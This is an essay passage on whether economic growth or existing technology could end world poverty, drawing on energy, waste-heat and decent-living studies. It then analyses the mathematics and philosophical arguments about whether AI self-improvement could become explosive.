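David McMullen argues in his book *Bright Future* that affluence for the whole world needs no unusual rate of growth. Roser's figures support him on the total. World growth has recently exceeded 2 per cent a year even in a poor decade. Premium Times' *Quarter of developing economies poorer than in 2019* reports that the World Bank expects the 2020s to be the weakest decade since the 1960s, with average growth of about 2.6 per cent a year. Even at that pace, the world economy would grow fivefold in 63 years.

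But Roser meant his figure as a minimum. It assumes that countries richer than Denmark let their incomes fall, that poorer ones stop growing when they catch up, and that nearly every country becomes much more equal. He does not expect any of this. In a more realistic version, average incomes rise by 2 per cent a year everywhere and the countries that would still be behind Denmark in 2100 catch up by then. The world economy would then be 7.2 times as large, which requires total growth of about 2.4 per cent a year. (The match with the result of Keynes's sum is a coincidence.)

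The global average also doesn't show which countries need to grow most. Ethiopia's average income was $3.30 a day, so it would have to rise nearly 17-fold to reach Denmark's. That would take 142 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or 58 years at 5 per cent. Roser notes that several countries have grown by more than 5 per cent a year in recent decades, and that Denmark was once as poor as Ethiopia and has since become more than 25 times richer. McMullen's claim is therefore right about the world as a whole, but the poorest countries would have to grow at rates that only the more successful poor countries have achieved so far.

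### What has happened to the poorest people

The record since 1990 gives reasons for both hope and doubt. The World Bank's *Poverty* page defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, about a tenth of Roser's line. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, mostly because of broad economic growth in East and South Asia. More than a billion people left extreme poverty through farming, factory work, trade and better government, while the world's population grew by about three billion.

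Progress has since stalled. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) says that more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today without faster growth per person. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* page estimates that 10 per cent of the world's population is extremely poor in 2026, only three percentage points lower than in 2015. It projects that about 9 per cent will be in 2030, with four in five of them living in sub-Saharan Africa or in fragile and conflict-affected countries. Income per person is still below its 2019 level in more than a quarter of developing economies, according to a Premium Times report on the World Bank's January outlook.

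The World Bank estimates that cutting extreme poverty to 3 per cent by 2050 would take growth of about 4 per cent a year per person, twice the rate of the past 25 years, according to the Vietnamese news report *Thế giới có 1/10 số người sống với mức thu nhập dưới* in Báo Mới. Even that growth would leave people far below Danish living standards. McMullen's argument relies on most of a century of growth, and people who are poor now would not live to see the result.

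The World Bank also says that growth is necessary but not sufficient, and that poor countries need better infrastructure, education and institutions. Compound growth describes what happens if an economy keeps expanding, but not how a country at war could start growing.

### Waste heat and the limits of energy

Growth has so far used more and more energy, almost all of which ends up as heat. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy calculated what would happen if energy use kept rising by 2.3 per cent a year. That rate is close to the historical one and makes the arithmetic simple, because it means a tenfold increase every century.

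The Earth's temperature settles at the point where it radiates as much heat into space as it receives. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, which gives Murphy's equation, in slightly simplified notation:

T = [(S + p) ÷ 4σ]^¼ + 33

T is the average surface temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the sun. p is the waste heat from human activity, which was only about 0.1 watts on the same measure in 2000. The 33 degrees are a rough allowance for the natural greenhouse effect.

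If p grows tenfold every century, the equation gives less than a tenth of a degree of warming after one hundred years and less than one degree after two hundred. The warming reaches about 6 degrees after three hundred years and 50 after four hundred, and the oceans would boil soon afterwards. Cleaner fuel would not remove this limit, since fusion reactors produce heat too. Murphy adds that energy use would exceed the sun's total output in about 1,300 years. He uses these figures to illustrate why energy growth must stop, and expects it to stop long before these limits are reached.

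Murphy's calculation correctly rules out endless growth in energy use, but plenty requires much less than that. He puts current energy use at 18 terawatts (trillion watts). If the world economy grew 5.1-fold and still used as much energy per unit of output, it would need about 92 terawatts. By his equation, the extra heat would warm the Earth by around a twentieth of a degree. Sunlight could in principle supply this energy. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), an earlier version of the argument on Murphy's blog Do the Math, estimated that solar panels covering all the land would produce about 7,000 terawatts, so 92 terawatts would require a little over 1 per cent of the land.

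### Can income grow without energy?

Income has also grown faster than energy use. In Murphy's data, the energy needed for each dollar of world output has fallen by 1.1 per cent a year. If that continued while the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, a fivefold rise in income would only about double energy use. If energy use stayed constant, the same improvement would still allow output to grow by 1.1 per cent a year, and the fivefold rise would take about 150 years.

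Murphy doubts that such improvement can last. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once efficiency gains run out, further growth has to come from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trading art. He imagines an economy that is half physical when its use of resources stops growing. If the whole economy still grows tenfold every century, the physical share falls to 5 per cent after a hundred years and 0.5 per cent after two hundred. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to people's incomes. Murphy thinks this absurd, because one person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price.

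The economics blog Noahpinion replied to an earlier version of this argument that air is already arbitrarily cheap and nobody has bought it all up. The comparison isn't quite fair, since air is plentiful and Murphy's argument is about things in limited supply. But Murphy's example has another weakness, because the physical part of the economy shrinks only as a share of a growing total. Buying all of it would still cost as much as half of the original economy's output. An ordinary rich person could not afford that. A monopolist or a cartel might, but governments would have good reason to stop them.

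Later models disagree about how soon heat would matter. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that past rates of productivity growth could support combined economic and population growth of about 1.2 per cent a year. In their fuller model, plausible assumptions lead to anything from a limit within a few hundred years to no limit at all. Slower population growth can postpone the limit, but so can faster growth, because it produces more inventors.

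Curtis and Lugauer modelled an economy damaged by waste heat and found that growth eventually slows to the rate at which people reduce the heat from each unit of output, which is only 0.4 per cent a year in their central case. In that case, the damage lowers output per person by less than 1 per cent in 2100 and by 19 per cent in 2200, but people in 2200 would still be more than twenty times richer than today. These losses probably also come too early, because the model has waste heat warming the Earth by one or two degrees by 2100, while Murphy's equation gives less than a tenth of a degree.

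Waste heat is therefore a poor argument against ending poverty by growth. Murphy's other objection, that people are already damaging ecosystems at the present scale of activity, is harder to answer. He also points out that greenhouse gases now trap about ten times as much heat as human energy use releases. A world economy five times larger could do unbearable harm long before its waste heat mattered. Roser agrees that no country yet produces what its people need sustainably, but he notes that many European countries have cut their carbon emissions while their incomes rose, even counting emissions from imported goods. How large the economy must become also depends on how much energy and material a decent life requires, which may be far less than the average Dane uses.

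## Could existing technology provide enough for everyone?

If a decent life requires little enough, people already have the means to provide it for everyone, and scarcity continues because of what they produce and how they share it. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins and the American anarchist Murray Bookchin both made this case around 1970. Sahlins argued that people can have plenty by wanting little, while Bookchin thought modern machines could give everyone a great deal. More recently, researchers have tested a modest version of the claim by calculating how much energy and material a decent life for everyone would use.

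### Plenty through few wants

An affluent society is usually defined as one in which people easily satisfy all their material wants. Sahlins observed in *The Original Affluent Society* that people can reach this state by producing much or desiring little. He called the second way "a Zen road to affluence" and argued that hunter-gatherers had taken it. According to *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, a later critique, he first presented the idea in brief comments at the "Man the Hunter" conference. The full version opened his book *Stone Age Economics* (1972).

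Sahlins relied on records of how long hunter-gatherers worked. In 1948, researchers observed two Aboriginal camps in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, one for fourteen days and the other for seven. People spent an average of four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, and ate more than 2,100 calories a day. They stopped when they had enough and often slept in the afternoon. Richard Lee watched a camp of 41 !Kung in Botswana for four weeks in 1964. About two-thirds of them supplied all the food, working 36 per cent of the time. Sahlins concluded that a working adult hunter-gatherer typically spends three to five hours a day on food.

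Sahlins argued that hunters owned little because they had to keep moving. A group soon uses up the food near its camp and has to go elsewhere, carrying everything it owns, so a second copy of a tool is a burden. He gave the same reason for why hunters sometimes killed infants and old people, whom the group could not carry even when it could have fed them. A society that does this has not ended scarcity in even the weakest sense, which includes medicine and some security.

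Sahlins had "serious reservations" about drawing general conclusions from Arnhem Land, where the observations were short and metal tools may have made the work easier. The working hours he reports also cover only getting food, while a modern worker's wage has to pay for housing and much else. Foragers' wants may not have been stable either. Sahlins quotes the anthropologist Lorna Marshall, who found that the !Kung had "a kind of material plenty" apart from food and water, but expected them to want more as they met Europeans. Xenos (2021) draws on Adam Smith and David Hume in *The Original Affluent Society and the Culture of Scarcity* to argue that modern societies keep producing new needs, so nobody can dismiss scarcity as mere ideology.

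Few people today could or would live as the !Kung did, but Sahlins's view of poverty does not depend on hunting. He wrote that poverty is more "a relation between people" than a small quantity of goods, and that it is a social status that grew up with civilisation. If so, producing more will not necessarily remove it.

### Plenty through machines

Bookchin (1971) argued in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* that scarcity had once given people a reason to accept private property, class rule, the patriarchal family and the state, but that twentieth-century technology had removed that reason. Machines could now make other machines, calculate faster than people and do the heaviest work, so he thought society could provide food, shelter, clothing and many luxuries without long hours of toil. He concluded that the remaining scarcity was artificial, and that capitalism was maintaining it, as well as the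 hierarchies that scarcity had once justified.

He wrote that society stood only on the "threshold" of post-scarcity, because a large stock of goods would not be enough. People would also need freedom from insecurity and domination. He therefore wanted to abolish private property and the state, distribute goods according to need, rotate jobs and cut working hours sharply. He thought this was necessary for survival as well as desirable, because firms that must compete and accumulate treat nature as raw material, and their machines had become powerful enough to ruin it.

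In his introduction to the book, Bookchin asserts that industry could provide abundance but does not measure it. He was thinking of the United States, which he said made more than half of the world's goods with little more than 5 per cent of the world's people. American industry might have been able to support Americans in comfort but not everyone else.

Bookchin also expected people to find the gap between what technology could do and what it actually did intolerable. He took the hippies, in whom Stent saw the end of ambition, as the first sign of a free society, and he thought the American system was ready to fall "at the lightest blow". It has not fallen in more than fifty years, so people can evidently live with such a gap for a long time. That counts against his forecast of a revolution but doesn't settle whether he was right about technology.

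### How much energy would a decent life use?

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates the least energy that could give everyone a decent life in 2050. It adds up the energy needed for each item on a list of goods and services. The total is final energy, meaning energy as it reaches the user, after losses in power stations.

The table gives the main contents of their basket and the average energy each part needs, in gigajoules (GJ) per person per year.

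| Part of the basket | Minimum provided | Energy (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,000 to 2,150 calories a day; a cooker and a fridge-freezer for each household | 3 |
| Travel | 5,000 to 15,000 km a year, depending on how densely people live | 3 |
| Housing | 15 square metres per person, at about 20 °C all year, with lighting | 1.5 |
| Water and waste | 50 litres of water a day, 20 of them heated; waste collection | 1.5 |
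| Health care | 200 square metres of hospital for each bed, medicines, emergency transport | 1.5 |
| Clothing, schooling and communication | 4 kg of new clothes a year; 10 square metres of school per pupil; a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household | 2 |
| Power supply, shops and freight | Whatever the other items require | 3 |

For each item, the researchers multiplied an activity level by an energy intensity:

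energy for a decent life = (a₁ × e₁) + (a₂ × e₂) + …

Here a is the amount a person uses in a year and e is the energy needed for each unit. For example, four kilograms of clothing at 100 megajoules per kilogram comes to 0.4 GJ. Heating water takes 96 to 220 kilojoules per litre, so 20 litres a day comes to 0.7 to 1.6 GJ a year. The values of e include indirect energy, such as the energy needed to make a fridge or build a school. The researchers spread the energy used to construct each building over its lifetime.

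The total is 15.3 GJ per person per year, or about 485 watts used continuously. The figure for each country ranges only from 13 to 18.4 GJ, mainly because of differences in climate and travel. For the whole population of nearly ten billion, this comes to 149 exajoules (EJ, a billion gigajoules) a year. That is over 60 per cent less than the world used when the study appeared, and roughly what it used in the 1960s, when it had a third as many people.

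The 149 EJ a year is equivalent to about 4.7 terawatts, while fivefold growth would require 92 terawatts at today's efficiency. The figures are not strictly comparable because the larger one includes losses in power stations, but those losses could not account for most of the twentyfold difference.

About 100 of the 119 countries in the comparison already used more energy than their populations would need for the basket. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues stress that this does not mean everyone in those countries lives decently. Some of the energy goes into inefficient machines, some into things that meet no basic need, and much to people who already have plenty. These countries have enough energy, which supports the claim that scarcity is a matter of organisation, but they may still lack other things. The researchers calculated the floor space of hospitals and schools but not the time needed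 to train the doctors and teachers.

### What the low figure depends on

The estimate assumes that every sector uses the most efficient technology available, and that new homes needing very little heating or cooling replace the world's entire housing stock. Renovating old homes to a high standard instead would change the total by less than 2 per cent, so the result does not depend on replacing every home. The figure covers steady energy use after the work is finished, and leaves out any surge if the rebuilding happened quickly. The researchers considered only what was technically possible, not what people could afford.

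It also assumes modest and nearly equal consumption. Four people share each 60-square-metre home. They eat little meat, waste little food, rarely fly, and mostly travel by public transport, by bicycle or on foot. People consume more only where they need more, such as for heating in a cold country.

The researchers relaxed these assumptions to see how much they matter. Reducing the average household to three people and allowing more floor space, meat, flying and car travel raised the requirement to about 24 GJ per person. Keeping the original consumption but assuming less advanced technology raised it to 26 GJ. Both changes together raised it to about 40 GJ, or just under 400 EJ in total, close to the 418 EJ the world used in 2019.

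So the world could probably provide any of these versions of the basket. The large saving requires both excellent technology and restrained consumption. Even the least restrained version is ambitious, since 40 GJ is about a quarter of what the average person in a rich country uses.

### Thirty per cent of present resources

In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (2024), Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan asked how much of the present economy the basket would take up. They used updated energy figures, added an estimate for materials such as metal, timber and crops, and assumed a population of 8.5 billion in 2050.

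| | Most efficient technology or larger changes | Current technology or smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy per person** | 14.7 GJ | 21.5 GJ |
| **Energy for 8.5 billion people** | 125 EJ (30% of 2019 use) | 183 EJ (44%) |
| **Materials per person** | 3.27 tonnes | 4.74 tonnes |
| **Materials for 8.5 billion people** | 28 billion tonnes (29% of 2019 use) | 40 billion tonnes (42%) |

"Current technology" means the best equipment already in wide use. The lower figure for materials assumes renewable energy, vegetarian diets, more flats, more building in wood, and a switch to public transport for just over half the distance now travelled by car. The higher figure assumes renewable energy, efficient cookers and a switch away from cars about half as large.

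The energy needed also depends on population. Providing the basket for 9.7 billion people, as in the 2020 study, would take 34 per cent of the energy used in 2019 with the most efficient technology and 50 per cent with current technology.

Hickel and Sullivan use energy and material use as a rough measure of productive capacity, and conclude that about 30 per cent of existing capacity would be enough for everyone. Their figures are weaker evidence that the other 70 per cent is free for other uses, because a sports car factory cannot make medicine without new equipment and staff, and a tonne of gravel cannot replace a tonne of copper.

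The same caution applies to the claim that the world could provide three times the basket within present limits. Three times 125 EJ is 375 EJ, which is within those limits, but three times the current-technology figure is 549 EJ, which exceeds them. Tripling the basket to raise living standards would also use nearly all of the surplus energy, leaving little unused to protect the climate.

### Does poverty fall when income rises?

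Hickel and Sullivan object that estimates of necessary growth, such as Roser's, measure poverty by income rather than by whether people can obtain particular goods. They cite the economist Robert Allen, who priced a bare subsistence basket in different countries for 2011. After the standard adjustment for price differences, the basket cost $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe and $4.02 in France, so a single poverty line in dollars could not show who had enough in both countries.

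Their main example is China. By the World Bank's method, 88 per cent of Chinese people were extremely poor in 1981 and none were by 2018. Measured by the cost of basic needs, extreme poverty averaged only 5.6 per cent from 1981 to 1990, when the state still kept food and housing cheap. It rose to a peak of 68 per cent during the market reforms of the 1990s, as the prices of necessities increased faster than poor people's incomes.

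If these figures are right, growth did much less for the poor in those years than the usual record suggests. However, a low official price helps only if shops have the goods, and price data alone cannot show whether they did. Hickel and Sullivan reply that China also did well on other social indicators in the 1980s for a country with its income. They accept that later growth helped China's general development. Direct data on food prices mostly end in 2008, so we can learn little from this example about China today.

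They argue that poor countries still need more industry and more total output, while rich countries could produce less of what people need least. They estimate that more than 80 per cent of the world's people lack at least one item in the decent-living basket, and cite a calculation that building what is missing by 2040 would take about 19 exajoules a year, less than 5 per cent of present energy use.

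### Benanav and plenty without full automation

The historian Aaron Benanav reached a similar conclusion by studying work. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he replied to writers such as Aaron Bastani, who expect machines to bring plenty by replacing human labour. Benanav agreed that the world has too few good jobs but disagreed about the cause. If machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per worker would be rising fast, but in rich countries it had been rising slowly.

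He blamed slow economic growth instead. As more countries built up manufacturing, they produced more than they could sell at a profit on world markets, so firms invested less and industry stopped creating enough jobs. Workers moved into services, where productivity is harder to raise. Most people could not afford to stay unemployed, so they took insecure and badly paid work.

Benanav argued that nobody needs to wait for full automation. People could share out the remaining necessary work, including the dull parts, and guarantee everyone housing, food, health care and education. Each person would then have more free time and no fear of losing the means to live. He defines abundance as this social relation, which no particular level of technology brings about. His definition resembles Bookchin's, but it does not depend on Bookchin's claim that machines have nearly abolished toil.

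Benanav's diagnosis might have to change if AI makes productivity rise quickly. His proposal would still apply, because people can share necessary work however much of it there is, but he needs to show that they would do it well without wages and profits to direct them. In essays for *New Left Review* in 2025, he proposed an economy in which democratic bodies direct investment towards several goals, such as efficiency, good working conditions and a healthy environment. These goals often conflict, and the democratic bodies could not settle the conflict with a single measure, as a firm does with profit. Benanav regards the resulting arguments as a proper part of democracy, but they would take time, and people who are impatient with meetings might have little influence.

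### Incentives, investment and redistribution

If everyone receives the basket whether they work or not, some people may work less. Sahlins describes a small-scale example in which a hunter who stores food must share it or lose the group's respect. Others may then stay in camp and live off the store, so the band ends up with less food.

A guaranteed minimum still leaves room for unequal incomes, such as higher pay for skilled or unpleasant work. Hickel and Sullivan cite an estimate that a level of inequality most people consider fair would add 40 per cent to the energy needed for the basket, bringing the total to 175 EJ, or 42 per cent of present use. With current technology, the total including this allowance would be about 61 per cent of present use.

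Paying for the efficient homes, railways and power systems is a harder problem. Hickel and Sullivan argue that private investors neglect unprofitable necessary goods, so governments should finance and plan them, guarantee jobs and incomes, and suspend patents where necessary. Suspending patents would spread existing technology faster, but it would also reduce the reward for inventing something better. Public research could make up for some of that loss, but how much is uncertain.

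Hickel and Sullivan believe that all this calls for "post-capitalist approaches", but the energy estimates do not prove that. The supplementary information to *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* says that, in theory, societies could provide the basket under many forms of ownership. Either a market economy with high taxes and good public services or a planned economy might manage it.

The case for existing technology is weakest on redistribution. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculate that energy use could fall by around 95 per cent in the countries that now use most per person, with everyone there still living decently. They admit that they "entirely avoided the most difficult question", which is how to get from the present world to that one. Hickel and Sullivan point out that many poor countries are also constrained because they have organised their economies around exports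 to rich ones and must satisfy foreign creditors. They propose debt cancellation and more trade among poor countries, but creditors control some of those decisions.

### Who decides what is enough?

Any basket reflects somebody's judgement. Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min, who drew up the list behind these studies, tried to limit their influence with three tests. Each item must satisfy at least one basic need and must not prevent other people from meeting theirs. It must also be either the only way to meet the need or the way most people in the world strongly prefer. A fridge passes because people almost everywhere want one and nothing else preserves food as well.

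These tests make the list less arbitrary, but they base it on present needs, which may have changed by 2050. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues accept this limitation and expect the list to remain useful for a few decades. The quantities also involve choices that the tests cannot settle, such as allowing 15 square metres of living space instead of 25.

Whether people would accept the basket depends on whether a government used it as a minimum or a maximum. As a minimum, it would be a large improvement for most of the world, and Hickel and Sullivan insist that this is how they mean it. But saving energy requires some kind of maximum. In one International Energy Agency scenario, everyone has access to electricity and clean cooking, with no limit on what rich people use, and this takes more than twice as much energy as the decent-living estimate.

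Ending material poverty requires only a floor on consumption, which takes little energy to provide. A ceiling on consumption would reduce environmental damage, and people in rich countries would feel it most. An average person there uses about 154 GJ a year and would have to live on a tenth of that to match the basket. Some people already choose to consume less, but Millward-Hopkins and colleagues describe them as exceptions who are mostly white and middle class. Many others would object to smaller homes and the loss of their cars. Some would object to sharing a home with three other people, which better technology would not change.

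## What would have to be true for AI to improve itself explosively?

Ending poverty through growth or existing technology would take decades, and neither route requires machines that improve themselves. An intelligence explosion could overtake both, for better or worse. I. J. Good thought an explosion would certainly follow the first ultraintelligent machine, but it would happen only if the gains from each round of improvement stayed large enough and the rounds became short enough. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out how large the gains and how short the rounds would have to be in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

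### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the capability of an AI system, measured on some numerical scale. Ord begins with an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how much each gain speeds up later ones. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

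Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating solves the equation. The table gives the solutions when A starts at 1 and k is 1.

| r | Solution | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 0.99 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | no value |

The first solution grows quadratically and the second grows exponentially. The third becomes infinite at t = 1, so it has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Halfway to that date, the three values are still fairly close, so rough early data might not show which curve AI was following.

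Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. A curve like the third must stop fitting the facts before t = 1, but it could be accurate until then, and capability might grow by many orders of magnitude in that short time.

### Faster than exponential, but no singularity

Capability might not grow in proportion to any power of A. Ord therefore considers any positive function f(A) as the speed of improvement. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

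t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral has a finite value, there is a singularity at that time. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral is 1, as in the table. For f(A) = A, the integral grows without limit, so exponential growth never becomes infinite.

The function A log A lies between these two. The integral of its reciprocal also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so it has no singularity. Yet the solution, A₀ raised to the power e^t, eventually overtakes every exponential if the starting value A₀ is above 1. At exactly 1, the logarithm is zero and A doesn't grow. From a start of 2, A is about 7 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, while the exponential 2e^t reaches only 40 at t = 3.

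AI research could follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's ideas. Ord notes that Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, preferred this equation to those with a mathematical singularity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But squaring the logarithm in A log A is enough to produce a singularity, and a small increase in the difficulty of research could remove the acceleration.

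### More AI labour against harder ideas

A standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones shows what determines r:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is ½, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

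The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could improve technology by the same percentage every year. Jones assumed that β is positive, so the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year.

AI could change this because better technology would also supply more researchers. In recent models, A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the compute devoted to research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

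dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this reduces to the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive only if r is above 1, so λ must be greater than β. This means the gains from extra AI labour must outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and the eleventh takes four years. Since small differences between λ and β have such large effects, Ord warns that we cannot predict what will happen from rough measurements near the borderline.

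The model also describes an explosion only in the amount of AI labour, leaving out any gain in intelligence. Ord thinks this may understate what could happen, since the AI researchers could try to make their successors cleverer as well as cheaper to run. But even unlimited efficiency might not produce every ability. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On other problems, performance might level off however much compute a company used.

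### The time each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design and train an AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and it largely determines whether there is a singularity.

Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months, as in Yudkowsky's sum for computer speeds. If each round adds at least some fixed amount of capability, capability passes every finite level within those 24 months.

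If no round can take less than one month, the first four still take 22.5 months, but the fifth takes a month instead of three weeks, and every later round also takes a month. Only five rounds finish within two years and about a hundred within ten. A finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, however large each gain is.

Rounds of self-improvement can even shrink towards zero length without producing a singularity. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, and their total length has no limit. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that the gains add up to infinity.

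If r = 2 and each round takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every round, whereas in the continuous version it became infinite by the end of the first round.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI took over the work from people, settle into a fast exponential once generation times could get no shorter, and finally level off.

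This should only partly reassure people who hope for gradual change. If each round of improvement took a month and raised capability by 10 per cent, capability would more than triple every year. Ord points out that research at ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress each year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. Vinge's singularity doesn't require any quantity to become infinite, so growth of this kind might still be fast enough to cause it.

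### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its progress would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect a slowdown.

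First, good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

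Jones's equation already accounts for this difficulty through β, which prevents an explosion only if it is at least as large as λ. Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests that β can be much smaller. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years, and eighteen times as much research was enough to keep up that pace, so β was only about a fifth of λ. If the chips themselves had done the research, the number of researchers would have grown three-million-fold, and progress would have accelerated sharply.

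That calculation treats a chip as a researcher and ignores the rising cost of factories and experiments. Each generation of chips also takes years to develop. Rounds of software improvement are shorter, but β for software may be quite different, and measured speed-ups at AI companies are better evidence about it.

Moore's law also appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for an explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If AI then took over the effort, growth would be proportional to A², which is the case in the table with a singularity. In Jones's terms, Bostrom assumed that λ is 1 and β is 0. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, which shows that β was above zero. But an explosion requires only that β be below λ.

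Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest is sped up. Building power stations and chip factories could delay AI research in the same way, much as weak links can hold back an economy. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration. But Ord's example of a dangerous speed-up is tenfold, so even a severe bottleneck may leave room for very fast change.

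The third reason is physics. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that circuits overheat if they use too much energy. Some limit will stop the growth of AI, but nobody knows how far away it is. Ord allows that growth might continue for many orders of magnitude or stop early because of the design of chips and neural networks, a shortage of training data, or flaws in the first system. Forecasters have no good grounds for assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached perfect intelligence.

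Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. He cites chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow far faster than it has.

This argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, and linear progress in ratings is exponential progress in odds. But the test for a singularity gives the same result on both scales, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment.

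Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Ord reports that it has grown at least exponentially in recent years, but he warns that it could become infinite if a system merely became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. A rising time horizon therefore technically meets Thorstad's challenge, but it is weak evidence that general intelligence is exploding.

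### Chalmers's argument from Turing

Chalmers's argument, set out earlier as three premises, relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could then produce a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

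As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will stay high for many generations. He adds that Turing may have been far better than other people at designing machines without being more intelligent than all of them. Chalmers had a partial answer, because his argument also works if design ability replaces intelligence throughout. Thorstad then questions whether Turing's machines had any design ability to increase.

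That last objection has weakened. AI systems now help write the code for new AI systems, and Ord cites one that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI. The objection about a single case is still sound, though Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold until machines have far surpassed people.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it does not guarantee an explosion. If each round of improvement adds 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase takes 73 rounds. Those rounds would take about six years at one a month, or 73 years at one a year. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it, which is compatible with either figure, but people would have much more time to adapt at the slower pace.

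### Does intelligence have an optimum?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC tests of reasoning, thinks it is wrong to picture intelligence as a quantity that can keep rising forever. In a post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, and that this efficiency has a maximum. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, and once a ball is nearly round, further improvement makes little difference.

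If people are already close to the maximum possible intelligence, nothing could be as far above them as they are above a mouse. Chollet accepts that machines will be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

Towell agrees that people learn efficiently from few examples, but disputes the point about tools. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but its owner can still think about only a few at once. A protein's shape depends on thousands of interactions, and scientists with powerful computers tried for decades to predict it before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. This is good evidence that people are far from the best possible performance on some problems, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, since AlphaFold is specialised and Chollet could call it one more tool that people built.

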